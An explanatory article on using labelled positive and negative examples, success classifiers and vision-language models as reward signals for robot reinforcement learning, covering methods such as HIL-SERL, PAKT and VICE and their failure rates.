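# Positive and negative examples as reward signals for robots trained with vision-language models

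## What is a reward specified by examples?

A robot that learns by reinforcement learning acts, then receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. It adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Engineers have traditionally written a separate reward formula for each task. A reward specified by examples replaces the formula with images, video frames or short descriptions, each marked as matching the goal or not. A learned function, called the reward model, then scores the robot's behaviour. Many recent reward models build on large pretrained models that handle images and text together. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods that use a pretrained model of this general sort to judge robot behaviour.

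### Observation, action, reward

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the robot receives an observation, here usually a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation. The program that maps observations to actions is the policy, and one recorded attempt at a task is an execution (papers also say rollout or trajectory). Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward over an execution. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes this total, counted from step t to the final step T, as the return:

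G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

Rewards differ in how often they carry information. The chapter's can-collecting robot has a sparse reward: it receives +1 for each can it picks up and zero the rest of the time. Its walking robot has a dense reward, received at every step in proportion to its forward motion. A sparse reward is simple to state but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm may move for a very long time before it receives any reward. A dense reward gives more frequent guidance but can teach the wrong behavior. In the chapter's example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them while losing the game. The chapter recommends rewarding what the designer wants achieved and leaving the method to the learner.

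### Why a simple goal is hard to program

Suppose the goal is "the red cup is on the plate". A simulator stores the position of every object, so the reward can be written in a few lines of code that check that the base of the cup lies inside the rim of the plate, at the right height, and that the gripper is open. Hand-designed rewards often have this form. Liang and colleagues give the example of a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as a bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open.

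A real robot has camera images, which are grids of pixels with no variable for the cup or the plate. To check the condition, someone has to build a vision system that finds both objects or add sensors to the scene. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, or accelerometers to sense the state of a door. This equipment has to be set up again for each new task, and the robot can't work in places that don't have it.

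A person can tell at a glance whether the cup in the picture is on the plate. Singh and colleagues use the fact that users often find it easier to judge an outcome than to write a program that judges it. But a typical training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, too many for people to judge. In practice, people label a small number of examples, and a reward model extends those labels to everything else the robot encounters.

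### What one positive image leaves open

Three photographs are enough to show the difficulty. In the positive example, the red cup is on the plate. In the first negative example, the red cup is on the table beside the plate. The second negative example is a near miss, which means it closely resembles success. It shows a blue cup on the plate. The robot's arm is folded back in all three photographs. The accompanying table shows the results of applying four candidate rules for the goal to each photograph. The correct answers are yes, no and no, in that order.

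| Candidate rule | Red cup on plate | Red cup on table | Blue cup on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red cup is on the plate | yes | no | no |
| Some cup is on the plate | yes | no | yes |
| A red cup is in view | yes | yes | no |
| The arm is folded back | yes | yes | yes |

Every rule fits the positive image, so the image alone doesn't determine whether colour, position or the robot's pose defines the goal. The plain negative rules out "a red cup is in view" and "the arm is folded back", but only the near miss rules out "some cup is on the plate".

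The choice of negatives also matters. If the photographer had taken both negative images with the arm stretched out, the rule about the arm would have matched every label, and a reward model could have learned to reward the robot for folding its arm. Even the three actual photographs don't fully specify the goal, because the rule "a red object is on the plate" fits all of them but would also reward a red apple on the plate.

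Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, describe the same gap. A goal image shows one successful outcome, but the designer cares about the whole range of them. For example, the robot's pose is irrelevant when the task is to arrange objects relative to one another, and the container's location is irrelevant when the task is to put an object inside it. They train their system on successes and failures from many other tasks so that it learns which factors usually matter. A user can then specify a new goal, such as a fork to the right of a plate, with a few positive images.

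The instruction can also narrow the goal, since it already contains "red" and "cup", but only if the reward model checks the image against those words. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that judges success learns to reject only the kinds of failure in its negative examples. To catch a wrong object, it needs either negatives that show wrong objects or a way to match the instruction to the scene.

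That connection can fail badly. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows a video of a robot told to place an onion into a big pot. The robot leaves the onion on the table and places an egg on the pot instead. The correct score is 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of four existing models that scored the video, one gave it 4 and three gave it 5. Wang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their own model, which gave it 1, so it shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

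### Two kinds of vision-language model

The judges in the onion example were vision-language models (VLMs). *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) defines VLMs broadly as models that can process both language and images. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) divides them into contrastive models, which match images with texts, and generative models, which produce text about images.

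Both kinds work with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an image or a text inside a model, and the part of the model that produces it is called an encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the visual encoder's output as a compressed view of the scene. The positions of vectors relative to one another matter more than the individual numbers, which rarely mean anything on their own.

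The usual measure of that relation is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If embeddings had only two entries, a text at (3, 4) would have similarity 24/25, or 0.96, with an image at (4, 3) and similarity 0 with an image at (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but their similarity is calculated the same way.

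The best-known image-text matcher is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N image-text pairs with every text in the batch, which gives N real pairs and N² − N wrong ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the wrong pairs. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes about 1.07 billion wrong pairs.

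After training, CLIP can compare an image with any description a user types, including one for a task it was not trained on. Rocamonde and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the robot's current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. For the cup task, the sentence would be "a red cup on a plate". The similarity measures how well the image matches the sentence, but it is not a probability that the task is complete, and no particular value marks success.

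Newer matchers keep this design. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still calls paired encoders of this type the dominant approach to learning reusable visual representations. SigLIP, one line of successors, changes the training objective so that the model judges separately whether each image-text pair matches. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added further training objectives, including captioning, and improved on the original at every model size.

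A generative VLM takes images and a question and writes an answer, such as "no, the cup on the plate is blue". A short program can then convert the answer into a number. Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2025) is a typical example and was one of the judges of the onion video. It consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can read. The vision encoder starts from SigLIP 2. The two kinds of VLM therefore overlap, since a generative model may use an encoder that was first trained to match images with captions.

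### Four meanings of "contrastive"

Papers on visual rewards use the word "contrastive" for four different things, and "positive" and "negative" change their meaning along with it.

"Contrastive" can refer to labelled examples of a goal, where a positive example matches the goal and a negative example shows a state or an attempt that does not. The photographs of the cup are contrastive in this sense.

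"Contrastive" can also refer to the training loss of image-text matchers such as CLIP. In CLIP's training, a positive pair is an image with its own caption, and a negative pair is that image with the caption of another image in the batch (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). These labels don't depend on whether the image shows a goal or a failure, so a flawless photograph of the red cup on the plate forms a negative pair with a caption about a beach. A reward built on CLIP therefore uses a model trained with a contrastive loss, even if the reward's designer supplies one positive description and no negative examples.

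A designer may instead score an image by comparing it with two descriptions, one of success and one of failure, for example "a red cup on a plate" and "a red cup on a table". This requires no further training. Rocamonde and colleagues use a milder version, in which the second description is a neutral baseline ("a humanoid robot").

Finally, the word can describe a comparison between two frames or two executions. The "contrastive discrimination" model in *Large Reward Models* (2026) receives two frames from different moments of an execution, in random order, and learns to prefer the later one. The losing frame need not show a failure, because both frames may come from a perfect execution.

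A model can be called contrastive because of its training loss, or because it compares frames, without ever having seen a blue cup on the plate marked as wrong.

### Which question the reward answers

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define a reward model for robots as a function that takes a sequence of observations o₁, …, o_T and an instruction c and returns a score for each step:

R(o₁, …, o_T; c) → r₁, …, r_T

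The definition doesn't specify what the scores mean. Liang and colleagues sort their 114 methods by what each one estimates. Some methods estimate whether the task is done or will fail. Others estimate progress, often as a number between 0 and 1, or which of two executions is better. Others estimate how well an execution is going using their own measure, such as the seconds left until completion. Hybrid models estimate several of these at once.

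A final-state judgment, a progress score and a comparison can all be correct about the same execution, but they are not interchangeable as rewards. If the robot sets the red cup on the plate and then knocks it off, a model that judges the final state should label the execution a failure, while a progress score should rise and then drop. A comparison might still rank this execution above one in which the robot never reached the cup.

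The question also affects whether the reward is sparse, as with a yes-or-no verdict at the end, or dense, as with a progress estimate. *TOPReward* (2026) derives both from the probability a VLM assigns to the task being complete. It uses the raw probability to detect success across executions. To track progress within one execution, it computes the probability on longer and longer stretches of the video and rescales the results.

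A single model's answers to different questions may contradict each other. Wang and colleagues had a VLM score executions and answers about videos from 1 to 5, and also compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. They trust the comparisons more because these agreed better with human rankings. However, a comparison gives only an order, which is enough to choose the best of several attempts but not to establish that even the best one put the right cup on the plate.

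The reward must be more reliable for training than for selection, because training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. Tian and colleagues conclude that the reward model's accuracy limits how much training can improve the robot. They also find that current models learn mainly from successful behaviour, which leaves them few examples of what to reject.

The simplest kind of reward model is a success classifier, which takes one image and returns only the probability that it shows the completed task. The reward is based on that probability.

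## How does a classifier trained on matching and non-matching images become a reward?

To build a success classifier for one task, a person drives the robot by remote control and marks the camera frames that show the task completed. Collecting the frames can take as little as five minutes. A small neural network then learns to separate the marked frames from the rest. During reinforcement learning, the network scores each new camera image, and a short rule turns the score into a reward. Early in training, nearly all of these new images show failures.

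### From labelled frames to a reward

Each training example pairs an image x with a label y, which is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative example. The network computes a raw score z for the image, and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks:

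L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a positive example, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

The designer still has to decide how to pay the robot. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, present a software package for training real robots that can use the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward:

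r(x) = log p(success | x)

This reward is close to 0 when the network's estimated probability of success, p, is close to 1, and becomes more negative as p falls. It is −0.01 at p = 0.99, −0.69 at p = 0.5 and −4.61 at p = 0.01. The reward is dense because every change in the network's output changes it. Each unfinished step also adds a negative reward, which favours quick success if success ends the execution. This can encourage early failure in a task where some failures also end the execution, since stopping early in any way avoids further negative rewards.

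The other common choice is a threshold τ. The robot receives 1 when p exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse and discards all differences below the threshold, so an almost correct placement gets the same 0 as one that is far off. A discount factor encourages the robot to finish sooner, because the learning algorithm multiplies a future reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.97, a success 25 steps away is worth 0.47 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.22.

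Using the classifier's output p as the reward at every step can favor slow robots over fast ones. Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) used this reward in *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, where a simulated humanoid had to grab and lift a cube within 50 actions. They noticed that executions that finished sooner earned less reward, and they treated the success rate as the more reliable measure. For example, ignoring discounting, a robot that hovers near the cube at p = 0.6 for all 50 steps earns a total of 30, while one that succeeds on the fifth step and stops earns at most 5.

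### What the ideal classifier learns

The output of a success classifier depends on which negative images a person collected and how many. To see how, let f₊(x) be the density of image x among the positive examples, meaning roughly how common such images are there. Let f₋(x) be its density among the negative examples, and let π be the fraction of training images that are positive. The average cross-entropy contributed by images like x is then

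−[π f₊(x) log p + (1 − π) f₋(x) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the condition for the best possible output at x:

π f₊(x) / p = (1 − π) f₋(x) / (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p*(x) = π f₊(x) / [π f₊(x) + (1 − π) f₋(x)]

The result is easier to read as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p*(x) / [1 − p*(x)] = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₊(x) / f₋(x)]

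The first factor depends only on the make-up of the training set and shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The second factor, the density ratio, compares how typical the image is of the successes with how typical it is of the failures.

The ratio explains the earlier example of the folded arm. A pose that appears only in the positives raises the ratio, so the classifier rewards it, while one that is equally common in both sets, whatever the cup is doing, cancels out and doesn't affect the ideal output.

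Successes may be more or less common in use than in the training set. If their share is now π′, the odds need a correction:

odds in use = classifier's odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

If a training set has 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, the odds of a positive are 1 to 5. If successes make up 1% of the frames the robot produces, the odds there are 1 to 99. An output of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, which the correction multiplies by 5/99 to give 0.45, or a probability of about 31%. For a real probability of 90%, the raw output would have to exceed 0.994.

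The correction has limited use during reinforcement learning because π′ keeps changing. A new policy may succeed in one frame out of thousands, and a trained one may succeed in every execution. The formula also assumes that only the mix of successes and failures changes, not how each looks. Successes may well look the same, but the failures in the training set came from a person deliberately doing the task wrong, and a half-trained policy fails in other ways. For an image unlike anything in either set, both densities are close to zero, so their ratio is undefined in practice and the labels barely constrain the score.

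### When successes are rare

A classifier that has learned the right distinction can still produce mostly false rewards. Suppose it accepts 98% of successes and 2% of non-successes, and 1% of frames are successes. Out of 10,000 frames, it would be expected to reward 98 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 non-successes, so about two-thirds of its rewards would be false.

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
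|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Non-success | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 98% of the frames, yet only 98 of the 296 rewarded frames, about a third, show a real success.

The same error rate looks worse over a whole execution. A robot that acts ten times a second produces 100 frames in ten seconds. If all of them show failure and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false reward is

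1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce this probability to about 10%.

Errors in real video are not independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A classifier that wrongly accepts one view of a badly placed cup will probably accept the next ten, while many other executions may contain no errors. This clustering makes the chance of a false reward in a typical execution lower than 87%, but it also makes the errors repeatable, so a policy can learn to return to a pose that reliably produces one. The SERL paper by Luo and colleagues warns that reinforcement learning can find states that fool the classifier, and their package includes an option to retrain the classifier on states the policy visits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also cautions that accuracy on existing recordings does not ensure reliability once a policy moves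 into new states.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the number of false rewards. On a test set with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a network that rejects everything is 83% accurate. A network that is 97% accurate makes 36 errors. Those errors could all be false positives, giving false rewards for 3.6% of the failures, or they could all be missed successes, giving no false rewards on the test set.

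Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, report results that distinguish missed successes from failures mistaken for successes. They trained a plain convolutional network, a standard design for images, on five demonstrations of each task. On five kitchen tasks, its accuracy averaged 82.4%. It detected only 52% of the successes, but 91% of the frames it accepted were real successes. On ten tasks from another dataset, its accuracy was 90.3% and it detected 83% of the successes, but only 62% of the frames it accepted were real successes. Successes made up about 32% of the kitchen test images and 14% of the others, which probably accounts for part of the difference, although the tasks differed too. The classifiers for the second dataset were more accurate, but using them as a reward would have rewarded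 the robot for failures much more often.

### The HIL-SERL recipe

The best-known system of this type is HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to train one- and two-armed robots on tasks such as inserting a RAM card, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. They trained a separate classifier for each task except whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, for which a person labelled the outcome of every attempt.

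The operator first chooses camera views that show whether the task is complete. Cameras on the robot's wrist are often enough, and fixed cameras at the side cover what the wrist cameras miss. The software crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier and the policy can use different views. When the robot had to pick up a USB connector and plug it in, the policy used two wrist cameras and a side camera, but the classifier used only the side camera.

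The operator then performs the task by remote control with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse that moves the arm. When the task is complete, the operator clicks the mouse's button to label those images 1, and the software labels all the others 0. Luo and colleagues typically gather 200 positive and 1,000 negative images this way in around five minutes, from about ten attempts of ten seconds each. Clicking is convenient, but a late click mislabels the first images of the completed task as negatives.

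The classifier starts from ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-10 turns each image into an embedding, and a new two-layer network converts the embedding into a score. Training with cross-entropy takes only 100 iterations. The 1,200 images are enough because the pretrained network already responds to edges, shapes and textures, so the new layers only have to learn which of these indicate success.

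For some tasks, Luo and colleagues then recorded additional frames that the classifier wrongly accepted or rejected, and used them to improve it. The finished classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate. The one for RAM insertion reached 97%, and the one for handing an object from one arm to the other reached 99%.

The operator then records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations and starts reinforcement learning. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to another toolkit for training robot arms, also separates demonstrations for the policy from labelled data for the reward model. During HIL-SERL training, the operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or starts to go wrong. The learning algorithm stores these corrections and keeps training on them along with the demonstrations.

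The policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each task. Most needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but threading a timing belt onto pulleys took six. Policies trained to imitate people, generally with the same amount of human data, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

How much of this is due to the classifier? Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method on three tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

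| Training | RAM insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, without demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with 200 demonstrations, without corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitation of human data, without reward | 29 | 41 | 46 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The imitation policy for flipping learned only from demonstrations, because corrections are impractical during such a fast movement. The other two policies also learned from corrections.

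The classifier's reward alone was useless on all three tasks, probably because the robot receives it only on completing the task, and an untrained robot almost never inserts a RAM card by accident. Policies trained on human data without a reward failed more often than they succeeded. Demonstrations and the reward together were enough for flipping, but dashboard assembly, in which two arms must align several pins at once, also needed corrections. The perfect scores therefore came from combining the reward with human data. All of these comparisons used the same classifier, so they do not show how much a better or worse one would have mattered.

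A classifier with a few percent of errors can support a policy with none. This may be because many of the classifier's errors fall in the frames just before completion, where a false reward comes a fraction of a second early and does little harm. Human demonstrations and corrections could also help by keeping the robot close to paths that end in success, so that real successes make up a larger share of the frames than the 1% in the example. Luo and colleagues did not test either explanation.

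The earlier SERL experiments suggest that a classifier is worth training when the arm's position doesn't show whether the task is complete. For inserting a component into a circuit board, a hand-written rule could compute the reward from the arm's position because the gripper held the component rigidly. Threading a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins required classifiers, because a flexible cable or a loose object can end up in different places for the same arm position. With 20 demonstrations per task, the policies for all three tasks succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

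### Near misses and the choice of negatives

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) followed the HIL-SERL recipe on four insertion tasks and gave more attention to the negative examples. The robot had to insert a peg, a RAM card, an electronics test fixture, and a busbar (a metal bar that carries power). Each task had its own classifier because success looks very different from one task to the next. Each classifier was again a pretrained ResNet-10 with a two-layer network on top, and the reward was 1 when its output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy learned.

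The operator held down a button while the task was complete, and the software labelled those frames positive and all others negative. This produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images for each task. The ratio of positive to negative images affects how strict a threshold is, so a threshold copied from one project to another can become stricter or more lenient. An output of 0.85 corresponds to odds of 5.67, and the training odds were 1 to 2, so an ideal classifier with a threshold of 0.85 would accept an image only if it were at least 11 times as likely to occur among the successes as among the failures. With HIL-SERL's usual ratio of 1 to 5, it would have to be at least 28 times as likely.

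Many of the negative images were deliberate near misses, including parts that were only partly inserted, parts seated lower on one side, and a RAM card touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang write that these images reduce false positives and make the sparse reward considerably more reliable. They report no comparison with a classifier trained without near misses, so the size of the effect on these tasks is unknown.

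Suppose that every negative image shows the RAM card held in the air. A half-inserted card looks much more like the positive images than the negatives, so the classifier will probably accept it. The policy needs these missing negatives most, because a robot learning to insert a card will spend much of its time with the card half inserted. Adding photographs of half-inserted cards raises f₋, the density of negative images in the density ratio, in that region. It also forces the network to use the small visual differences between a seated card and an unseated one.

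Adding more easy negatives helps much less. If the network gives a card in the air a 0.01 probability of matching, another photograph like it adds a loss of only 0.01. A near miss that the network scores at 0.9 adds 2.30, as much as about 230 of the easy photographs. For the same reason, collecting extra frames of the classifier's mistakes, as HIL-SERL does, is an efficient use of an operator's time.

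Easy negatives are still necessary. A training set with only near misses would contain no images of an empty table or a dropped card, so the network's response to them would be unpredictable. Mouliets and colleagues included more failures than successes because they expected the robot to encounter more of them. Their simulated dataset contained 6,400 images from ten sessions, each with 200 successes and 440 non-successes, and they varied the position of the robot's arm between sessions. The positives also need variety, for example in the position of the gripper.

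In PAKT, policies trained with the new system succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. The HIL-SERL version that Johannsmeier and Narang ran for comparison reached 88% on RAM insertion, 85% on the busbar, and at least 99% on the other two tasks. All versions received their reward from a classifier, so the classifier does not explain these gains. The new system changed how the arm executes movements and how the operator guides it. A version with only the new movement control reached 99% and 98% on the two harder tasks. Only the RAM results are averages over repeated training runs, and a single operator supplied all the human guidance.

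### A new camera, light or object

A classifier trained on a few minutes of video learns from only one workplace, with a particular table, camera angles and shadows. If one of these changes, every new image differs from the training images, including those that show successes. The classifier may then reject real successes, which leaves the robot without a reward, or accept failures. Adjusting the threshold fixes the problem only if successes still score higher than failures.

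Mohtasib and colleagues tested this in kitchen experiments with new backgrounds and objects that were absent from the training images. The plain network was 82.4% accurate but found only 52% of the successes. They then added two training goals: predicting how far the task had progressed, and domain adaptation, which trains the network to produce similar features in the old and new settings. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, and the share of successes found rose to 91%. This type of domain adaptation requires images from the new setting, but not labels for them. More demonstrations in the old setting helped much less, with only a small improvement between five and ten.

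The clearest measurements of how camera changes affect rewards come from general reward models, which score many tasks instead of one. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared rewards for the same simulated execution seen from two camera positions. The second view changed the reward from an existing model, ReWiND, by 18.5%, and the reward from DiTaR, the model the paper proposes, by 3.2%. In one example, zooming the camera changed ReWiND's average reward by 42.2% and DiTaR's by 1.4%. Single-task classifiers may react differently, but there is little reason to expect them to be more stable, because they usually learn from far less varied images.

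Changes in lighting can be just as disruptive. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained HIL-SERL policies at one workstation and tested them under different light. At 60% of the largest shift they tested, success rates fell to 43% for RAM insertion, 50% for USB insertion, 33% for wiping a table and 13% for a circuit-breaker task. These figures are for the policies, but the reward classifiers in the HIL-SERL recipe are probably vulnerable to the same change because they use the same type of pretrained image network and similar camera images.

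Zhang and colleagues' remedy might also protect classifiers. They used a generative video model to relight recorded executions and kept the original actions and rewards, since lighting does not affect whether the connector is in the socket. Retraining on the relit recordings raised success under the new light to between 83% and 100%. Relighting a success classifier's labelled frames would likewise produce new positives and negatives without new labelling, though Zhang and colleagues applied the method only to policies.

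New objects pose a different problem because they can change the correct answer. A new lamp doesn't change whether a RAM card is seated, but when the task calls for a red cup, an image that would show success shows failure if the cup is blue. Even with general reward models, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training policies against them increased wrong-object failures along with successes. The operator of a single-task classifier can add images of the blue cup to the negatives and retrain, but must first anticipate the mistake or wait for the robot to make it.

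## Can positive examples alone specify the goal?

Users can't anticipate every way a robot might fail, so several methods ask them only for positive examples. Most of these methods still train on negatives, which they collect automatically from the robot's own attempts. This works well while the robot nearly always fails, but becomes harder as the robot improves, because more of the attempts collected as negatives are successes.

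### Distance to a goal image

The simplest approach uses one goal image g and rewards the robot for making its camera image x look like g:

r(x) = −‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖

φ(x) can be the pixels of x or its embedding, and cosine similarity can replace the distance. The method needs no negative examples, and no further training if it uses an existing embedding model.

The distance to the goal image counts everything in the picture, and the robot's arm is usually the largest thing that moves. Suppose the arm covers 20% of the image and the red cup covers 1%. Moving an object changes about twice its area, because it uncovers one patch of background and hides another. If the cup is on the plate but the arm is in a different pose from the goal image, about 40% of the pixels differ. If the arm is in the right pose but the cup is still on the table, only about 2% differ. The failure gets a much better score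 than the success, and it is easier to reach because the robot only has to move its arm.

A learned embedding can have the same weakness. Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, tested an embedding trained on the order of frames in videos of successful attempts. The embedding gave a high score to an image in which the arm matched its pose in the goal image but had not picked up the block. In the successful attempts, the arm and the block move together, so a model can estimate progress from the arm alone.

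Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. They rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to where it had ended up in a successful attempt. The robot moved its gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

A single goal image can also be too specific. In another of their tasks, the robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time. A classifier trained on images of different slots let it choose a slot, and it usually chose the nearest one. A goal written as a sentence is also a single positive example. The next section covers a test of such goals in driving.

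### Labelling the robot's own attempts as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method, known as VICE, that replaces the single image with a set of success examples and collects the negatives automatically. It repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the software records the states it visits.
2. A classifier learns to separate the user's success examples from those states.
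3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, using the classifier's output to compute the reward.

Retraining the classifier each round protects against exploitation. If the policy finds a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, images of that pose become negatives in the next round, and their score falls. A classifier trained only once would keep rewarding the pose.

Fu and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation. The classifier trained once used the same success examples, plus negatives from a policy that moved at random. They also trained policies with the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

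| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. VICE did better than the fixed classifier on all three tasks and better than the true signal on two. The true signal gives no guidance outside the goal region, whereas the classifier's score can rise as the robot approaches. However, results with the true signal varied widely on the walking task, with a standard deviation of 1.35.

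VICE needed 500 success states as positive examples for walking, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing. The maze and pushing tasks used camera images. Five minutes of labelling with the HIL-SERL recipe produces about 200 positive images, so avoiding hand-labelled negatives did not necessarily save work.

### Why the classifier's signal fades

VICE labels every state the policy visits as negative, including the successes. Early in training the policy rarely succeeds, so nearly all the labels are correct. As the policy improves, more of the labels are wrong.

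The effect on the ideal classifier follows from the density ratio in the previous section. Let ρ be the share of the policy's states that are successes, and assume that they look just like the user's examples. The density of image x among the policy's states is then

q(x) = ρ f₊(x) + (1 − ρ) f₋(x)

where f₊ and f₋ are the densities of successes and failures. If the user's examples and the policy's states have equal weight in training, the ideal output is

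D(x) = f₊(x) / [f₊(x) + q(x)]

At an image that only successes produce, f₋(x) is zero, and the formula reduces to

D(x) = f₊(x) / [f₊(x) + ρ f₊(x)] = 1 / (1 + ρ)

The classifier's output for a perfect placement of the cup starts at 1. It falls to 0.77 when 30% of the policy's states are successes and to 0.5 when all of them are. This happens even though the placement is just as good, because identical images now appear under both labels.

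An image that only failures produce still gets an output of 0, so the ideal classifier continues to rank success above failure. How much the fading matters depends on the reward rule. With PAKT's threshold of 0.85, the robot would stop receiving rewards once more than about 18% of its states were successes. If the reward were the logarithm of the output, the reward for a success would drop from 0 to −0.69, still far above the reward for a failure. VICE uses the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). For a success this equals log(1/ρ), which falls from 4.6 when 1% of states are successes to 0 when all of them are.

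ρ is a share of states, not of executions. If every execution ends at the first successful frame and lasts 100 frames, ρ is only 1% even for a perfect policy, and the signal hardly weakens. It weakens much more when the robot has to hold the cup in place or the camera keeps recording after the robot has finished.

Sampling negatives from the full history of attempts can also help, because it keeps early failures in the training set. If a classifier were trained only on the latest attempts of a perfect policy, the training data would contain no failures, so nothing would keep the scores of failures low.

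The derivation describes an ordinary classifier, but the one in VICE has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a | s)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing that action, and p is the part the network learns. An output of 1/2 is the intended end point, where the policy matches the examples. In theory p still holds the information about success, because π accounts for changes in the policy. This depends on training reaching that end point. SERL's option to retrain the classifier is also VICE, but Luo and colleagues describe it more simply. After each iteration, the software adds all visited states to the negatives and updates the classifier. An ordinary classifier used this way has no separate term for the policy, so the derivation applies to it directly.

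### Asking a person about selected states

Singh and colleagues cut the number of positive examples by having the software query the user during training. At regular intervals, it shows the user one image from the robot's recent experience, and the user marks it as a success or not. They called this method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), and VICE-RAQ combines it with VICE.

The software asks about the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last question. Singh and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain example, a common approach in machine learning, did not work well. Asking about the highest-scoring image targets false positives, which are failures that the classifier scores highly and the errors that a policy exploits.

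In VICE-RAQ, a person's "yes" adds the image to the positives, which partly offsets the wrong negative labels that VICE gives to successes. A "no" adds nothing to the training data, because VICE already treats the image as a negative.

On a real robot arm, each task started with 80 goal images. The robot asked 25 questions during about 90 minutes of training to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 during about four hours of training to drape the cloth, and 75 during about three hours of training to shelve the book. The questions covered less than half a percent of the robot's steps. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

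| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Queries only | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

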